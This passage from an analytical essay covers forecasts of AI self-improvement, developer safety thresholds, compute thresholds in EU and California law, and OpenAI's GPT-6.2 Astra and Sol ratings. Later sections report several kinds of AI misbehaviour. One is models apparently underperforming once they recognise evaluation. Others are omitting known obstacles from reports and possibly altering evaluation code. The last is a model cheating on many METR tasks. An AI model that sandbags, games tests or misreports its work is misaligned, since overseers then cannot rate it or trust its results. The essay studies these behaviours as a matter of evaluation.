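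where $E$ is now the compute spent on experiments, $\beta$ describes how much harder ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. After a while, the percentage growth of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

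where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more training compute. If $\gamma$ is constant, the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would double the time a horizon takes to double, from seven months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether $\gamma$ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. They don't regard this as decisive because the comparison covers only two families, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the curves flatten a little for the largest models.

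They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. The one-year horizon that Kokotajlo requires would be delayed even longer.

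The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so a million automated researchers would contribute nothing without more chips. This rules out a software-driven acceleration. The assumption is hard to reconcile with METR's November 2026 findings about Anthropic, which, if right, mean that AI labour had already produced most of a twofold acceleration in the company's progress. Whitfill and colleagues also rely on time horizons growing at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but METR's later figures show a much faster rate since 2024, which compute growth doesn't seem to explain.

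Even so, the slowdown they describe is a realistic possibility. Epoch AI reported on its research page *AI scaling* on 18 November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That figure doesn't measure research compute, but if research compute had been growing 3.6-fold a year and slowed to the same 2.6-fold, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about five and a half months under their formula.

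### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra expected slower progress than has occurred, while the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, has so far been too fast. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would substantially speed up AI research in 2027 and that superintelligence would follow by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In August 2026, the group estimated that reality had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 was nearly right, but its prediction that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026 seems to have been wrong.

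Kokotajlo's dates have moved back and forth. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Three months later, his own median was mid-2028. Such shifts within a year are reasonable responses to new evidence, but they show that the dates are uncertain by at least a few years. The group's forecasts since August also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause in training or a new law could delay the actual date without proving the forecast wrong.

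*Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo's 2021 essay forecasting the years to 2026 got most things right, apart from some dates and a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. The blog post's author was helping with *AI 2027* at the time, so this isn't a neutral assessment.

Recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. Redwood Research had expected horizons on easily verified software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were 20 times as long. Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google found an error in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he attributes it to the use of automatically graded benchmarks, which he says omit the messier parts of the work. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail.

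Both could be right, because a model may have a horizon of weeks on software with a good set of tests and of less than an hour on a vague research problem. A requirement of "one year at 80%" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. The horizon on open-ended AI research matters most for self-improvement, but there is the least data on it.

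## Thresholds that developers and laws have set

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI's effect on AI research into their safety policies. Unlike a forecaster, who can change a threshold whenever new evidence arrives, they must decide whether each new model has crossed one. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it was releasing had crossed one of its thresholds. These decisions are a practical test of premise 5, that researchers can anticipate such crossings.

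### How developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability it tracks. In the second version, from April 2025, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement when its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it if it is a better research scientist than people are, or if it brings about a generation of improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

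According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company published the first version in December 2023, well before models came close to such abilities. To reach High under that version, a model had to carry out open-ended machine-learning work on the company's real code that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. The 2025 definition concerns the help that researchers actually get, so a model that could do this work but that nobody used would meet only the old definition.

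Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used the test of whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, for a yearly factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. The 2024 policy also set a lower threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

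Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds for speed and autonomy in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost.

| Threshold | What has to happen | When the developer can know |
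|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a good engineer as an assistant | Once staff use the model, or earlier from substitute tests |
| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | An agent outperforms human research scientists | After testing the model |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the 2024 time | After several months at that pace |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | After months at that pace, or earlier by projection |
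| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster | After the fact |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any team working on better AI | After testing the model |

None of these thresholds refers to parameters, training compute or context length. Like Burtsev's reproduction number, they depend on the company as well as the model, so the same model could be above a threshold at one company and below it at another.

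Crossing a threshold based on speed takes especially long to detect. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the pace doubles, the newest model will be 3.75 points ahead of the old trend after three months. The standard error of a difference between two scores is about 2.8 points, so this lead could easily be noise. After six months the lead is 7.5 points, and the company can be fairly confident that it is real. The problem is worse for OpenAI's Critical threshold. At four weeks a generation, a company would complete about three generations in the three months it might take to confirm the pace.

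A company could act sooner by projecting the trend, which Anthropic's 2024 policy explicitly allowed. But this projection extrapolates over time, while premise 5 requires extrapolating over scale.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

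Both laws use compute to decide which developers to supervise. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. Neither law treats its figure as the point where self-improvement begins. A developer can challenge the EU presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the figure.

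California's law lets large developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess those thresholds. The framework must also cover risks from the models a company uses internally. Those models would do most of the AI work on a successor.

The model size that corresponds to a compute threshold depends on the amount of training data. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives about 290 billion parameters for the EU threshold and about 910 billion for the Californian one. With a fixed 15 trillion tokens, it gives about 110 billion and 1.1 trillion. Meta used about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. That model was far from able to automate AI research, so passing $10^{25}$ FLOP was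 evidently not enough to produce that capability.

As better algorithms reduce the compute an ability requires, new models with today's frontier abilities could fall below California's compute threshold, and later below the European one. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, and a California state department must regularly recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law.

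Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. They don't count the computation a finished model uses when it runs, or its context window, memory or scaffold. A change in context management raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points without changing its training compute. Regulators who wanted to know whether an agent could improve itself would have to test the whole system, much as the companies do.

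### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

In July 2026, none of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on their abilities and safety tests. The report rated Astra High and Sol below High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the next day. Both models had the same ratings for the other dangerous abilities: Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

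Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of five self-improvement tests, which it divides into an initial and a secondary stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
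| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model on one task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a model on data from a machine-learning competition |

These tests involve work like that of the engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, but they do not measure whether a model helps as much as giving every researcher at the company such an engineer. The debugging test is probably the closest to daily research, since it uses failures from OpenAI's own projects. NanoGPT is the most directly relevant to self-improvement, because training a model to the same accuracy in less time saves compute, though a saving on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

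All five tests also give the model its goal, so they can't show whether it would choose a worthwhile experiment or abandon a bad idea, which is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed. OpenAI's definition of High doesn't require that kind of judgement, so this limitation doesn't undermine the rating, but it does mean that a model could reach High and still be far from Critical.

Zvi, who has written commentaries on many system cards, thinks the tests are incomplete on their own but good enough when combined with the experience of staff who use the model. He was most impressed by the NanoGPT result, which he called a "huge jump", and he thinks it shows how quickly AI can go from barely helpful to very helpful once it is good enough. The jump could come from an emergent ability or from small gains in reliability that compound, and it isn't possible to tell which from a finished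 model's result.

According to Zvi, the gap between Astra and Sol was very small on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although several other tests showed substantial differences. He found too few data points to tell whether Astra was above the previous trend. A rating with only two outcomes hides this kind of detail. If High began at 70 on some scale, models that scored 69 and 71 would get different ratings despite being almost equally useful.

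The test scores could also understate what Astra can do. OpenAI found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi suspects that this led the model to underperform on some of the biology tests, which is his best explanation for their conflicting results. If a model did the same on self-improvement tests, its developer could place it below a threshold it had already passed.

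Astra and Sol were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A scientist who relies on an incomplete report may build on an experiment that didn't work. OpenAI's risk analysis covers the possibility that a model alters evaluation code, produces unsuitable training data or gives a misleading account of an experiment. Such contributions could pass review and weaken later models, so a laboratory might appear to be speeding up even though some of its gains were false.

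### What the two ratings show about scale

It's unclear whether the difference between Astra and Sol supports premise 2, that self-improvement needs a large enough model, because OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count, training data or training compute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. These descriptions suggest that Astra is larger.

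Prices are a poor substitute for parameter counts. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from Cognition, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. This doesn't imply that Astra has five times as many parameters, because the cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model writes and what OpenAI charges for each, as well as on the model's size.

The two models may differ in other ways that matter as much as size. OpenAI could have given Astra more reinforcement learning on research tasks, or trained Sol to imitate a stronger model's answers. Outsiders would need to know the size of both models and how OpenAI trained them to use the ratings as evidence about scale. Even then, two models would not be enough to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steady rise. That would take scores, not just ratings, from a series of models trained with one method, like the Delphi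 models in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

The ratings provide slightly more evidence about context length. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released at High, which implies that the earlier Astra was below that level. So a million-token window was not enough by itself to reach High. It may still have been necessary, since an agent that works on training code has a lot to read.

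OpenAI adapted a third version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary conversation and released it in ChatGPT about a week later. It too reaches High for self-improvement, according to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. If that is right, a model doesn't have to be a specialised research product to reach High. Outsiders also can't learn much from OpenAI's product names about which differences in training put one model above the threshold and another below it.

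### How much warning OpenAI had

OpenAI defined its High threshold long before it rated a model at that level, but defining a threshold is much easier than predicting when a model will cross it. OpenAI based the published rating on tests of GPT-6.2 Astra itself. The rating shows that a company can recognise that a model has crossed a threshold before releasing it, which is a weaker claim than premise 5.

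OpenAI had also been late to discover a crossing in cybersecurity, where its decision is better documented. In early August 2026, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model about four weeks later, on 3 September. That much time is useful if the main danger is misuse by customers, because a company can delay the release or add safeguards.

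It is less useful for self-improvement, because a model can speed up research inside the company as soon as staff start to use it. OpenAI used both GPT-6.2 models internally. It described Astra as the first *externally* released model at High, which leaves open whether an earlier internal model had reached that level.

AI still appears to be some way from the Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and concluded that it did not enable fully automated AI research or reach that threshold, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a new test from Epoch AI.

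METR's evaluation nonetheless shows how hard it would be to rate a model near the threshold, because the rating might depend on how cheating is counted. Sol cheated on more tasks than any public model METR had tested. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It could still rule out full automation, presumably because Sol was far enough below that level for other evidence to be enough.

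### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has to measure the pace of its own progress, and its early evidence came partly from asking staff how much AI helped them. METR criticised this survey evidence as weak in May 2026. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reports a randomised trial by METR, found that 16 programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools of 2026 are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys.

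Even an accurate survey would not answer Anthropic's question, because productive staff still have to wait for experiments. As an illustration, suppose the pace of progress is proportional to

$$L^{a}K^{1-a}$$

where $L$ is the effective amount of research labour, $K$ is the compute for experiments and $a$ is the weight on labour. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. With the same compute and $a = 0.5$, that would exactly double the pace. With $a = 0.3$ it would raise the pace only 1.5 times, and a doubling would require a tenfold gain. If the true gain was twofold instead, progress would be 1.4 times as fast with the higher weight and 1.2 times with the lower one. The same survey answer can therefore put the company at the threshold or well below it.

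Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which allows it to cover many tasks but could introduce a consistent bias.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast the company progresses. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, and needs supervision on the work it leads, so the effect could be larger or smaller. A 26% share is compatible with a twofold acceleration but doesn't establish it, and Anthropic reported that same month that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration.

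On 5 November METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, mostly due to AI. This sounds different from Anthropic's finding, but the two can be reconciled. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone has then raised the pace to 1.8, and other causes, such as more staff and chips, account for the rest. If the credit is divided this way, a total acceleration of exactly twofold cannot meet a test that requires AI alone to double the pace. The findings also cover different periods, and Anthropic required the acceleration to last.

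The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with the period before October 2025. If progress had already sped up by October 2025, Anthropic would have reached a doubling sooner under the older baseline. METR's estimate is also so close to two that a 20% error in either direction would change the conclusion.

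Anthropic's models might also have improved faster for reasons other than automated research. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index but had roughly caught up by November. Zvi says its steeper trend may partly reflect catching up, along with more resources and a change of focus. A company that is behind can learn from the leader's published results and released products. If catching up explains much of the faster improvement, the pace should slow now that Anthropic is no longer behind, even if Claude continues to take over more of the work.

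Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the matter, so METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's report on itself, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce. For more than a year, Anthropic had seen Claude get much better at speeding up training code, but those gains didn't show when the company's overall pace of progress would double. If the acceleration began soon after October 2025, the first independent estimate to put it at about twofold came around a year later.
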